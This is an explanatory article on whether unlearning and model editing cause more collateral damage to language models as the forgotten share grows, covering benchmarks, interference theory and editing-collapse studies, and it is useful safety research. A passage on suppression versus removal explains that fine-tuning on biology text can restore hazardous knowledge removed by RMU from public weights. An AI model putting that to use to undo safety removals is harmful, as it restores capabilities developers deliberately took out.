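# Does targeted capability removal degrade as the removed fraction grows?

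## What it means to remove a growing share of a model's knowledge

Targeted capability removal is the attempt to remove one chosen part of what a trained language model has learned without changing the rest. That part may be a single fact, the text of a book series, or a whole subject such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Much of the early interest came from privacy law and copyright disputes. AI safety has since added another motive, because a model that lacks the knowledge needed to build a weapon cannot provide it to a user.

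A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a series of arithmetic stages called layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The numbers that a piece of text produces inside the layers are its activations, and they last only while the model processes that text. The weights are the permanent numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what each layer does to its input. Training means repeatedly running text through the model and adjusting the weights slightly so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability.

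Nobody decides which weights will hold which fact. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting something from a model is therefore unlike deleting a row from a database, which leaves the other rows intact. The weights that help produce one fact may help produce many others, so any removal risks collateral damage, meaning worse performance on anything the developer meant to keep.

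Removing one fact may do too little damage to measure, but it may not be enough to remove a capability. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has lost a specific chemical synthesis route may reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry that remains. Anyone who wants to remove the capability then has a reason to remove the surrounding knowledge too, which increases the share removed.

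### Unlearning, editing and ablation

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give an example from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles. Before unlearning, the model Zephyr-7B-beta could name the geology author born in Karachi on a given date in 1975. Afterwards, it replied that the author's full name was not mentioned. The most basic technique, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the target text less probable. Many methods add a second term to the training objective to preserve performance on other text.

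Model editing changes a few weights so that a model gives a new answer to a specific factual prompt. For example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed the answer to "Paris" by altering the weights of one middle layer, using a formula that minimizes the disturbance to other associations in that layer. An edit replaces an answer instead of leaving the model without one. Edits are easy to count, so they are convenient for studying what happens as the number of changes rises.

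Ablation switches off chosen parts of a model to study or remove what they do. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Setting the output of the five heads that mattered most for mathematics to zero lowered scores on mathematics tests by up to 60% and barely affected performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers also found "universal" heads, whose loss damages many abilities at once, so the result depends heavily on the choice of heads.

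### The reference model and the trade-off curve

To measure a removal, researchers need a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. In the news half of the *MUSE* benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), both sets consist of BBC articles, with questions about their content.

The usual ideal for removal is a model trained from the start without the target data, called the forget set. By this standard, a score of zero on the forget set does not by itself make a removal perfect. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define the ideal formally in *Position*. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $D \setminus F$ everything else. Because training involves chance, each dataset yields a range of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained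 on $D \setminus F$, and approximate if the two distributions are within some chosen distance of each other.

A model that never learned a set of facts can still score above zero on questions about them. In MUSE, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about the news articles in the forget set, while a model that never saw those articles scored 33.1, since partly right answers earn partial credit. Plain gradient ascent lowered the score to 0, far below that of the model that never saw the articles, and also lowered the score on the retain set from 55.2 to 0.

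The choice of baseline also affects what counts as damage. Suppose a developer removes a large body of mathematical reasoning examples, and the model becomes worse at mathematics in general. Yoon and colleagues hold that true unlearning has to produce that loss if a model trained without those examples would be equally poor at mathematics. Measured against the original model, the same loss looks like harm done by the method. The choice matters more as the forget set becomes larger and more useful, because the model trained without it gets weaker.

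Retraining a large commercial model is usually too expensive, so benchmarks start from an existing model instead. They give one copy a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) on the forget and retain sets together, and fine-tune a second copy on the retain set alone to serve as the reference. This shortcut may make removal look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, includes a proof that knowledge added by fine-tuning can be removed without damaging held-out knowledge, by going back to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Knowledge from the original training has no such earlier model to go back to, and under the proof's assumptions, removing it always does some damage to held-out knowledge. Most of what a real model knows about dangerous biology comes from its original training.

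Hazardous capabilities may have no definable forget set. WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, does not correspond to any identifiable portion of the training data. Without a forget set, researchers need a substitute for the reference model, such as a smaller model trained on filtered text.

Given the two sets and a reference, researchers can plot the retain–forget trade-off, a curve showing how much retained performance is lost at each level of forgetting. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measured both using loss, the penalty a model incurs when it gives the true next word a low probability. They ran each unlearning method at four to six settings, from gentle to aggressive, and recorded how far loss rose on biology and on everything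 else. They then compared models at a single level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in biology loss. They stopped each run once its biology loss exceeded that of a model trained without biology by a small margin, because they considered any further rise to be damage rather than forgetting.

### Four quantities that go by the name of "fraction"

The simplest way to measure the removed fraction is to count facts or training examples. MUSE enlarges its news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) using the same kind of article, so the amount grows while the subject matter stays the same.

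The breadth of subject matter removed is different from the amount of text removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia with parts of it left out. Their weak filter dropped articles classed as biology, and their strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter removes more text, but its reach into neighbouring fields may matter more than the extra volume. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that damage from unlearning fades with distance from the forget set. Across 100 different forget sets, under gradient ascent on one 8-billion-parameter model, the most damaging set had 2.15 times the impact of the least damaging, a difference that a count of what was removed would not show on its own.

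Another way to measure the removed fraction is to count model components. Bair and colleagues switched off five attention heads, a tiny share of the thousands in a modern model, and the model lost most of a broad skill. Removing a small fraction of the components can therefore remove a large fraction of a capability, so a figure such as "5% of the neurons" is a poor measure of how much knowledge has been removed.

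Removal depth is how far performance on the target falls, and people often confuse it with the other three. It can change even when the forget set stays the same, as two MUSE results on one set of news articles show. Gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's outputs on retained text close to the original left the forget score at 50.2 and the retain score at 44.8. Without that term, both scores fell to zero, and the loss of retained performance relative to the reference model rose from 18.5% to 100%.

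Experiments that enlarge the forget set can also increase the depth of removal, meaning how thoroughly the target is suppressed, without anyone noticing. If a method makes a fixed number of passes through the forget set, a set four times as large leads to about four times as many weight updates. The extra updates may suppress the target more thoroughly and disturb the rest of the model more, and in a plot of damage against size, all of the damage would appear to come from size. A fair test holds depth constant as the forget set grows.

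### All at once or one request after another

A developer can remove a thousand items in a single operation or in ten successive batches of a hundred, each applied to the model produced by the previous one. MUSE treats handling a single large request and handling a series of requests as separate properties, which it calls scalability and sustainability. The two approaches can degrade the model by very different amounts, even when the total removed is the same.

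Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, compared joint and sequential removal at matched levels of forgetting. As the number of tasks grew, general performance declined mildly under joint removal and much more sharply under sequential removal. They give two reasons for this. The first is that the harm from each round adds up. They also found that early rounds partly erased the targets of later rounds, especially when the targets were similar. The later rounds were still applied at full strength, so they overshot, which the paper calls cascading degradation.

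In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B. A single removal had minimal impact, but accuracy on both forget and retain data fell rapidly within 25 successive requests. This decline doesn't seem inevitable. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that removed 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80. The model stayed close to the retrained reference on the forget set throughout, and its performance on retained data was still decent. A collapse over many rounds therefore shouldn't be attributed only to the total amount removed, since the removal procedure also matters.

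### What would count as degradation with scale

Let $c(n)$ be the collateral damage after removing $n$ items at a fixed depth. $c(n)$ is expected to increase with $n$. A stronger claim is that the average damage per item, $c(n)/n$, also increases. Another is that damage stays modest up to some number of items, beyond which the model collapses. The invented figures below show retained accuracy, in percent, on a four-option test where guessing scores 25 and the untouched model scores 80.

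| Items removed | Proportional damage | Accelerating damage | Threshold damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| 100 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 44.4 | 25.0 |

In the proportional column, each item removed causes a loss of 0.02 points. In the accelerating column, the average loss per item rises from about 0.01 points to 0.036. Measurements up to 100 items would not be enough to distinguish the three columns, and distinguishing the last two would require measurements between 100 and 1,000. Plotting 10, 100 and 1,000 at equal spacing would make the steady loss in the proportional column look like a sudden drop.

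Removal may also become less effective as the target grows, leaving more of the target in the model. This is partly the same problem as increased damage, because a developer can either remove the target fully and accept the extra damage or cap the damage and accept incomplete forgetting.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports real sequences of each kind, from four successive requests to remove news articles. With a standard method, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. Adding a term that keeps the internal representations of forget-set text separate from the rest held the score nearly flat, from 0.423 to 0.410. With the same term at a weaker setting, the score collapsed, going from 0.473 to 0.415, 0.103 and then 0.061. All three runs used the same requests, so the amount removed cannot alone determine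 the shape of the curve.

Some of the stability of the method with the full-strength term probably came from forgetting less. Its forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the four requests, while the standard method's rose from 0.556 to 1.000.

### Suppression and removal

A model may score low on the forget set because its knowledge has been suppressed, meaning that the model no longer shows the knowledge but still stores it in its weights. The discussion so far assumes that a low score means the knowledge is gone. But a model that refuses every question about a subject, for example, would pass many of the standard tests.

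Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the difference directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only as the ideal reference. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, and fine-tuned both on Korean. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the reference learned it. A fresh model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something from its original training, even though its behaviour nearly matched the reference's.

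*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that what a model reveals depends on its final stage, which turns internal representations into words, while the information it still encodes depends on the earlier layers. Making the final stage insensitive to a subject can therefore suppress output about it while leaving the representations intact. The survey *SoK* (2025) similarly concludes that gradient ascent teaches the model to treat the target data as a cue for unlearned behaviour.

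Whether a method hides knowledge or removes it matters for scale, because hiding may require far less change to the model. To suppress a subject, a model has to recognise it and divert the response, and there is no obvious reason why the change needed for this should grow in proportion to the number of facts suppressed. Removal has to separate those facts from whatever else shares their weights. If damage stays flat as the forget set grows, the method may remove knowledge cleanly at any size, or it may have removed very little.

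Relearning speed helps to show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Shilov and colleagues tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method that pushes a model's activations on target text towards a random direction while holding others in place. After they used RMU to remove biology, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text restored the model's original performance. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens. Wybitul and colleagues, who also targeted biology in models of the same size, found that RMU did by far the least harm to other knowledge. Its losses on retained knowledge were about a hundred times smaller than those of a method that forces the weights far from their starting values. That may be a good trade-off for a developer who only serves the model through a filtered interface, but once the weights are public,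 anyone with some biology text can undo the removal.

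## What theory predicts when many facts share the same weights

One simple kind of memory stores many facts on top of one another in a single matrix, a rectangular grid of weights. For this kind of memory, one can calculate exactly how much each change disturbs everything else. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used it in *Knowledge in Superposition* to explain why language models fail after many edits. In their formula, the damage depends on whether many small disturbances cancel or add up, which may differ between a random collection of facts and facts about a single subject.

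### The feed-forward layer as a key–value memory

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. The feed-forward part takes a vector $x$ (a list of numbers), multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

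The middle vector, $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, typically has four times as many entries as the input, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Geva, Schuster and colleagues compared this structure to a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In this comparison, each key is a set of weights in the first matrix that responds to some pattern in the text, and its value is the matching set of weights in the second matrix. A layer has as many memories as the middle vector has entries.

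Hu and colleagues use "key" and "value" differently, following Meng and colleagues' work on editing. Their key $k$ is the whole middle vector, and their value is the output $v = Wk$. For the Space Needle, the key would be the middle vector at the last piece of the name, and the value would carry information that later layers turn into "Seattle". A single matrix can hold many of these pairs.

The number of pairs matters because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that needs more features than that has to give them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, three neurons can give three features directions at right angles, but the directions of six features would have to overlap. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for matrix memories that holds however the keys arise.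 When a memory looks up one key, the other stored pairs also contribute to the result, and this contribution is called crosstalk. If the mean squared crosstalk is $\varepsilon^2$, a memory with $d$ key dimensions can hold at most $d(1+\varepsilon^2)$ pairs. The limit is $d$ with no crosstalk, and only $2d$ even when crosstalk is about as strong as the stored value.

### Changing one fact

The existing keys form the columns of a matrix $K$, and the matching values form the columns of a matrix $V$. The derivation assumes that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit from keys to values, so $WKK^T = VK^T$. The matrix $C = KK^T$ records which key dimensions are active, and which are active together, across ordinary text. Researchers estimate it from Wikipedia.

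An editor wants a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that gives one key $k_e$ a new value $v_e$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } \hat{W}k_e = v_e$$

The standard method for a constrained problem like this introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ to enforce the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{W}C = VK^T + \Lambda k_e^T$. Subtracting the original condition $WC = VK^T$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_e^T$, and multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the update:

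$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - Wk_e}{(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_e}$$

The vector $C^{-1}k_e$ determines how strongly each input triggers the change, and $\Lambda$ determines what the change adds to the output. The inverse of $C$ gives less weight to directions that are common among keys from ordinary text, so the edit relies more on what is distinctive about $k_e$. To remove a fact instead of replacing it, a developer could choose a $v_e$ that leads to a refusal.

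### Interference after n edits

Repeating the update $n$ times adds one such term per edit:

$$W_n = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^T$$

Now take some other fact $j$ that nobody edited. Its value used to be $W_0k_j$. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_j$ shows that the value has moved by

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{u_i \cdot u_i}$$

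Here $u_i = C^{-1/2}k_i$ is key $i$ after whitening, a rescaling that makes the keys vary equally in every direction. The vector $\delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own target, and $p(k_i,k_j)$ is the share of that change that also applies to fact $j$. If $p$ is 1, fact $j$ changes as much as the edited fact does, and if $p$ is negative, it changes in the opposite direction.

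The coefficient $p$ therefore measures how much two keys still overlap after whitening. Suppose a memory holds only two keys, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. They look similar, since their dot product is 8, compared with 10 for either key with itself. Most of this similarity comes from the large first entry they share. $C$ has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and whitening turns the keys into about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. These are at right angles, so $p$ is zero and an edit to either fact does not change the other. A third key in the same two dimensions could not be at right angles to both.

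If $p(k_i,k_j)$ is zero for every edit, every term in the sum is zero, so the value of fact $j$ doesn't change, regardless of the number or size of the edits. Hu and colleagues call this lossless editing. The same formula applies to facts that the editor has already changed, except that only later edits affect each of them, so the oldest edits tend to degrade the most.

### Random facts and one coherent domain

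This worked example uses invented numbers and does not come from Hu and colleagues. The keys have $d = 16{,}384$ dimensions, corresponding to a layer whose input has 4,096 entries, and every edit changes its own target by one unit.

If the overlaps are random with a mean of zero, the disturbances to an untouched fact partly cancel. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, here $1/128$ or 0.008, so the total disturbance after $n$ edits grows like a random walk, roughly as $\sqrt{n/d}$. If instead every overlap is exactly 0.01 and every edit pushes in the same direction, nothing cancels and the total is $0.01n$.

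| Edits | Interference with random overlaps | Interference with constant overlap and aligned changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 100 |

The two cases are almost identical after one edit, so a test on single edits would not distinguish them. After 1,000 edits they differ by a factor of 40. Both conditions in the last column matter, because if the overlap stayed at 0.01 but the edits pushed in unrelated directions, the total after 1,000 edits would be only about 0.32.

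The random case is a reasonable model for a mixed set of facts, such as a singer's native language, the maker of a phone and the capital of a country. The aligned case fits a coherent domain better. Facts about how pathogens spread probably have keys with many features in common, and a developer removing them may push them all towards the same refusal. This would put other facts that share those features at risk, such as harmless biology. Football results would have almost no overlap with the edits, so a broad test like MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, could miss most of the damage.

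The aligned total reaches 10 only if every edit keeps its full size. In the formula from Hu and colleagues, $\delta_i$ is the remaining distance to the target, which is smaller if earlier edits have already covered part of it. If all the edits aim for the same refusal and each covers only the remaining distance, the untouched fact moves by $1 - 0.99^n$ units after $n$ edits, which is 0.63 after 100 edits and almost 1 after 1,000. Limiting each edit to the remaining distance prevents the overshoot that Wuerkaixi and colleagues observed in sequential unlearning, but the untouched fact still ends up at the refusal.

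Suppose also that the loss on a retained fact rises with the square of the distance its value has moved, which is often a good approximation near a minimum. Random overlaps would then cause loss in proportion to $n$, and aligned ones in proportion to $n^2$. On this reasoning, removing unrelated facts should cause damage that grows in proportion to $n$, and removing a coherent domain should cause accelerating damage to neighbouring facts.

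### Overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in eleven models, from GPT2-Small to Llama2-13B. They took 128 facts that all the models completed correctly, recorded each key at the last token of the subject's name, and calculated $p$ for every pair. In every layer of every model, $p$ was non-zero for some pairs. The values averaged zero, with most very close to zero and a few large. Without whitening, the angles between keys did not tend towards 90 degrees.

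Overlap appeared to fall as models grew. Hu and colleagues infer this from kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values. Kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, though the Llama 2 models scored relatively low for their size. It is an indirect measure of overlap because it describes the shape of a distribution, not the size of its values. More direct evidence comes from their lists of the most strongly overlapping pairs in the first layer, where the 20th-highest value was 0.61 in GPT2-Small, 0.53 in GPT2-Medium, 0.35 in GPT2-Large and 0.07 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

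But GPT-J also had seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00 in both directions. One pair was the Russian speakers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues conclude that if an edit in this layer made French the native language of one, it would do the same to the other. They suggest that such pairs are closely related facts, but another pair was Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from rival companies. More likely, the pairs overlap because their names end in the same piece of text. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer works in parallel with the first attention step, so its input contains nothing from earlier in the name. If this explanation is right, these extreme values are weak evidence about the middle layers, where editors usually make their changes.

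The sample also limits what the zero mean can show. Most facts in a random selection of 128 have no close neighbour, so the overlaps should look random. A sample of 128 virology facts might have a mean overlap well above zero, and the aligned case depends on that mean.

### From overlap to failure

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the "fundamental reason" why repeated editing fails. Their algebra shows that this update rule can disturb an untouched fact in the edited layer only if some overlap is non-zero. It doesn't show that the overlaps in real models are large enough to cause the collapse that other researchers observe.

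They write that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends towards infinity. This conflicts with their own measurement that the overlaps have a mean of zero, because such overlaps should largely cancel. Linear growth would need the overlaps and the changes to line up, which they did not test.

The interference also depends on $\delta_i$, the size and direction of each change, which they did not measure. Each $\delta_i$ depends on the matrix left by earlier edits, so the changes could grow as the model drifts. A model might then fail because the changes had become very large, even if the overlaps were tiny.

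In their one experiment on the consequences, Hu and colleagues applied the editing method ROME repeatedly to GPT-J. The model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it no longer gave the right answers. This confirms that repeated editing causes forgetting, but they did not check whether the facts with the largest overlaps were forgotten first. That check would have tested the explanation with little extra work.

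Overlap is best seen as a source of risk, because the damage it causes also depends on the update rule. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines each update to directions that retained keys barely use, which keeps interference near zero even though the keys overlap as much as before. Measuring how much damage overlap causes requires comparing models that differ in overlap and little else.

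### How many training examples can an algorithm delete?

A separate line of theory counts deleted training examples instead of edited facts. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines deletion capacity as the largest number of examples an algorithm can delete while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable. The resulting model must also be nearly indistinguishable from one trained without those examples, and the guarantee must hold even if an adversary chooses which ones to delete.

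For a dataset of $n$ examples and a model with $d$ parameters, one algorithm has a proven deletion capacity of at least order $n/d^{1/4}$. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of every example in advance without using information about which ones are later deleted, has a capacity of only about $n/d^{1/2}$. With 10,000 parameters, these capacities are a tenth and a hundredth of the dataset, leaving aside constants and the strength of the guarantee.

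Their algorithm stores the curvature of the loss and uses it to estimate where the best parameters would be without the deleted examples. It then adds random noise to hide the remaining error. When $m$ examples are deleted, that error can reach order $(m/n)^2$, so the noise has to grow at the same rate. Their bound on the extra loss has one term proportional to $m$ and another proportional to $m^2$.

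The dependence on the number of parameters is avoidable. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) established exactly how many examples methods based on differential privacy can delete. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) then proved that ordinary gradient descent with noise added afterward can delete on the order of $n\sqrt{\alpha}$ examples, where $\alpha$ is the extra loss the developer will accept. For a fixed $\alpha$, this is a constant fraction of the data, however many parameters the model has.

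Their result implies that the worst-case extra loss grows with the square of the fraction deleted, so doubling the fraction can quadruple the extra loss. No algorithm can improve on this relationship in general.

A coin-flip example, also used by Sekhari and colleagues, shows where the square comes from. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads from 1,000 flips, half of them heads, and its extra loss is the squared error of the estimate. If an adversary deletes 100 heads, the estimate falls to 400/900, or 0.444, and the extra loss is 0.003. Deleting 200 heads lowers the estimate to 0.375 and raises the extra loss to 0.016, five times as much. Deleting 200 flips at random would barely change the estimate, so one-sided removal does far more damage than random removal of the same size, as it did with the edits.

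This damage comes from the missing data, not the algorithm, since a model trained from scratch on the remaining flips would make the same error. Deletion capacity therefore counts losses that a comparison with a retrained model would not count as collateral damage. It also treats some intended effects as failures, because the extra loss covers new data of every kind in the original training distribution, including the kind the developer deleted. A model that became bad at virology after losing its virology texts would score worse, even if that was the purpose.

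The guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Sekhari and colleagues require a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and they limit how fast the loss and its curvature can change. They leave non-convex losses to future work. The bounds from Allouah and colleagues on new data require strong convexity, meaning the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so a developer can't use either bound to calculate how many documents could safely be deleted from a language model.

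Even in the convex setting, the number of examples to delete can be a poor guide to how hard deletion is. Allouah and colleagues show that deleting one example can take longer than retraining if that example is sufficiently unlike the retained data. They avoid this problem by changing the original training to ignore extreme gradients, so their solution doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

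### Damage close to the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, ask which retained examples an unlearning method harms more than retraining would.

Their simplest result concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They delete one example with features $x_f$ by taking $T$ steps of gradient ascent. For a retained example $x_q$, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by

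$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \cdot c \cdot \sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. The angle brackets denote the dot product, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on $x_f$, the step size and the number of steps, but not on $x_q$. A retained example with half the overlap suffers a quarter of the damage.

The proof also shows why removal depth matters. Each step multiplies the model's error on the deleted example by the same factor, which is greater than 1. If the factor is 1.1, the error is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50. The retained example's prediction shifts by the growth in that error times $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle/\langle x_f,x_f\rangle$, which is Hu and colleagues' coefficient $p$ without the whitening. Extra steps on a larger forget set could therefore make the damage grow exponentially.

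For larger forget sets, Dolgova and Stich analyse a method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set. They use logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label, with at least as many features as training examples. The forget span is the set of all directions that combinations of the forget examples can produce. Apart from a general shrinkage of the weights, the damage to a retained example depends on its projection onto this span, so only the shrinkage affects examples at right angles to it.

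In a space of 16,384 dimensions, 1,000 forget examples with random directions span about 6% of the dimensions. A random retained example then has about 6% of its squared length inside this forget span, or about 0.25 of its length, the same figure as in the random case for edits. A thousand examples from one narrow subject may differ only slightly, so most of their length lies in a few directions. Removing them would affect closely related knowledge heavily and most other retained knowledge very little. The breadth of the subject matter may therefore determine how widely damage spreads, while the number of similar examples has more effect on its severity.

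Further training on retained data repairs only part of the harm. In the same setting, Dolgova and Stich prove that fine-tuning on the full retain set can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retained training example. An error remains on new examples that have a component in the forget span. A developer who tests the model only on the examples used for the repair would miss this error.

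They also tested image classifiers, where the proofs do not apply. They unlearned half of the couch training images from a model that recognises 100 kinds of object. Gradient ascent left overall test accuracy at 69.6%, 2.5 points below the retrained model. But accuracy on the couch images that were meant to stay was 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that damage is also local in language models. To limit it, they sample nearby retained examples more often during unlearning.

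### Deep networks

None of these proofs covers a whole deep network. Hu and colleagues' formula is exact for a change to the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer, because the keys entering that matrix are computed earlier and the change does not affect them. The formula gives how the layer's output moves, but not how that affects the model's answer. Later layers might absorb a small movement completely, then give a wrong answer once it passes some size. Gradual interference could then produce a sudden collapse, and the formula does not predict the point at which that would happen.

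Most unlearning methods change many layers, which changes the keys that reach the later ones. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested how far this makes the combined edits depart from a simple sum. He removed facts one at a time from three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, using a method that calculates each removal with a formula. In one version, he calculated all the removals on the original model and added them up. In the other, he recalculated each removal on the model left by the previous one. If removals were independent, both versions would give the same weights. The weights differed by 61% to 71% of the total size of the edit.

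The order of removal also mattered, especially for related facts. Removing the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in opposite orders produced models that differed by 81% to 100% of the size of the whole edit. For the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, the difference was 47% to 68%. In one model, the loss on an untouched fact about the Colosseum was 0.85 after one order of the two Paris removals and 6.50 after the other. The statistics that correspond to $C$ also drifted further with every removal for every untouched fact Schessl tracked, whereas Hu and colleagues treat $C$ as constant. Schessl used only six facts and one edit strength, so the size of these effects in large models is unknown.

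Even unrelated edits may not stay independent. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) tracks successive edits to models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed a varied set of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small group. Assuming that edits overlap randomly would then be too optimistic for a long series, because the disturbances would stop cancelling as the series went on.

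## Experiments that count edits, from one fact to two million

Researchers have tested how damage accumulates by changing one fact after another in the same model and measuring what else the model loses. In 2024, some models broke down after about a hundred edits, but by 2025 researchers had used one method to make two million. The models were similar in size, so most of the difference comes from the rules for calculating each update.

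### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), mainly with ROME and MEMIT. ROME, which Meng and colleagues used to change the Space Needle's location to Paris, edits one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. The new facts came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. No subject appeared twice, so no edit directly contradicted an earlier one.

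CounterFact also includes neighbouring facts, which are about different but related subjects. For the Space Needle edit, a neighbouring fact might be the location of another Seattle landmark. The model passes if it still rates Seattle as more likely than Paris. Because the test compares only two answers, a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge should score about 50%.

With ROME, almost every new edit worked until a point somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts. Before that point, the model slowly lost neighbouring facts, earlier edits and some of its skill at four general language tasks. Then a single edit caused it to lose almost all its earlier edits, fail the language tasks and stop responding properly to new edits.

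Particular edits caused these collapses, not the number of edits, although the pattern looks like threshold damage. When Gupta and colleagues applied the edits that had triggered the collapses, which they call disabling edits, to an untouched model, it still broke. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Longer sequences may collapse more often simply because they are more likely to include a disabling edit. If one edit in 500 were disabling, a sequence of 100 edits would have an 18% chance of including one, and a sequence of 1,000 an 86% chance.

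MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. On GPT-J, it began to collapse after about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits. The edit that triggered the collapse did no such harm when it was applied first, so accumulated changes probably did matter here. GPT-J kept its general skills for most of the sequence, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

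### A coding error behind ROME's collapse

ROME's disabling edits came from a mistake in its published code. The update formula from the previous section divides by $(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_e$. In ROME, the key $k_e$ should be an average over several versions of the prompt, each preceded by random text. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used this average in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. The two keys are usually similar, but when they are not, the denominator can fall close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

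Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same fault in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for disabling ones. Nearly all the disabling facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. These models represent the first token of a text very differently from later tokens, so the bare key did not resemble the average. One disabling edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity (higher means worse text prediction) from 69 to about 26,000. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity after any of these edits was 71.

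The same denominator appears in Hu and colleagues' formula for interference. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 12.78 makes the effect on every other fact about 300 times larger, so even tiny overlaps could have caused a collapse. The collapses are therefore poor evidence that facts in these models overlap heavily.

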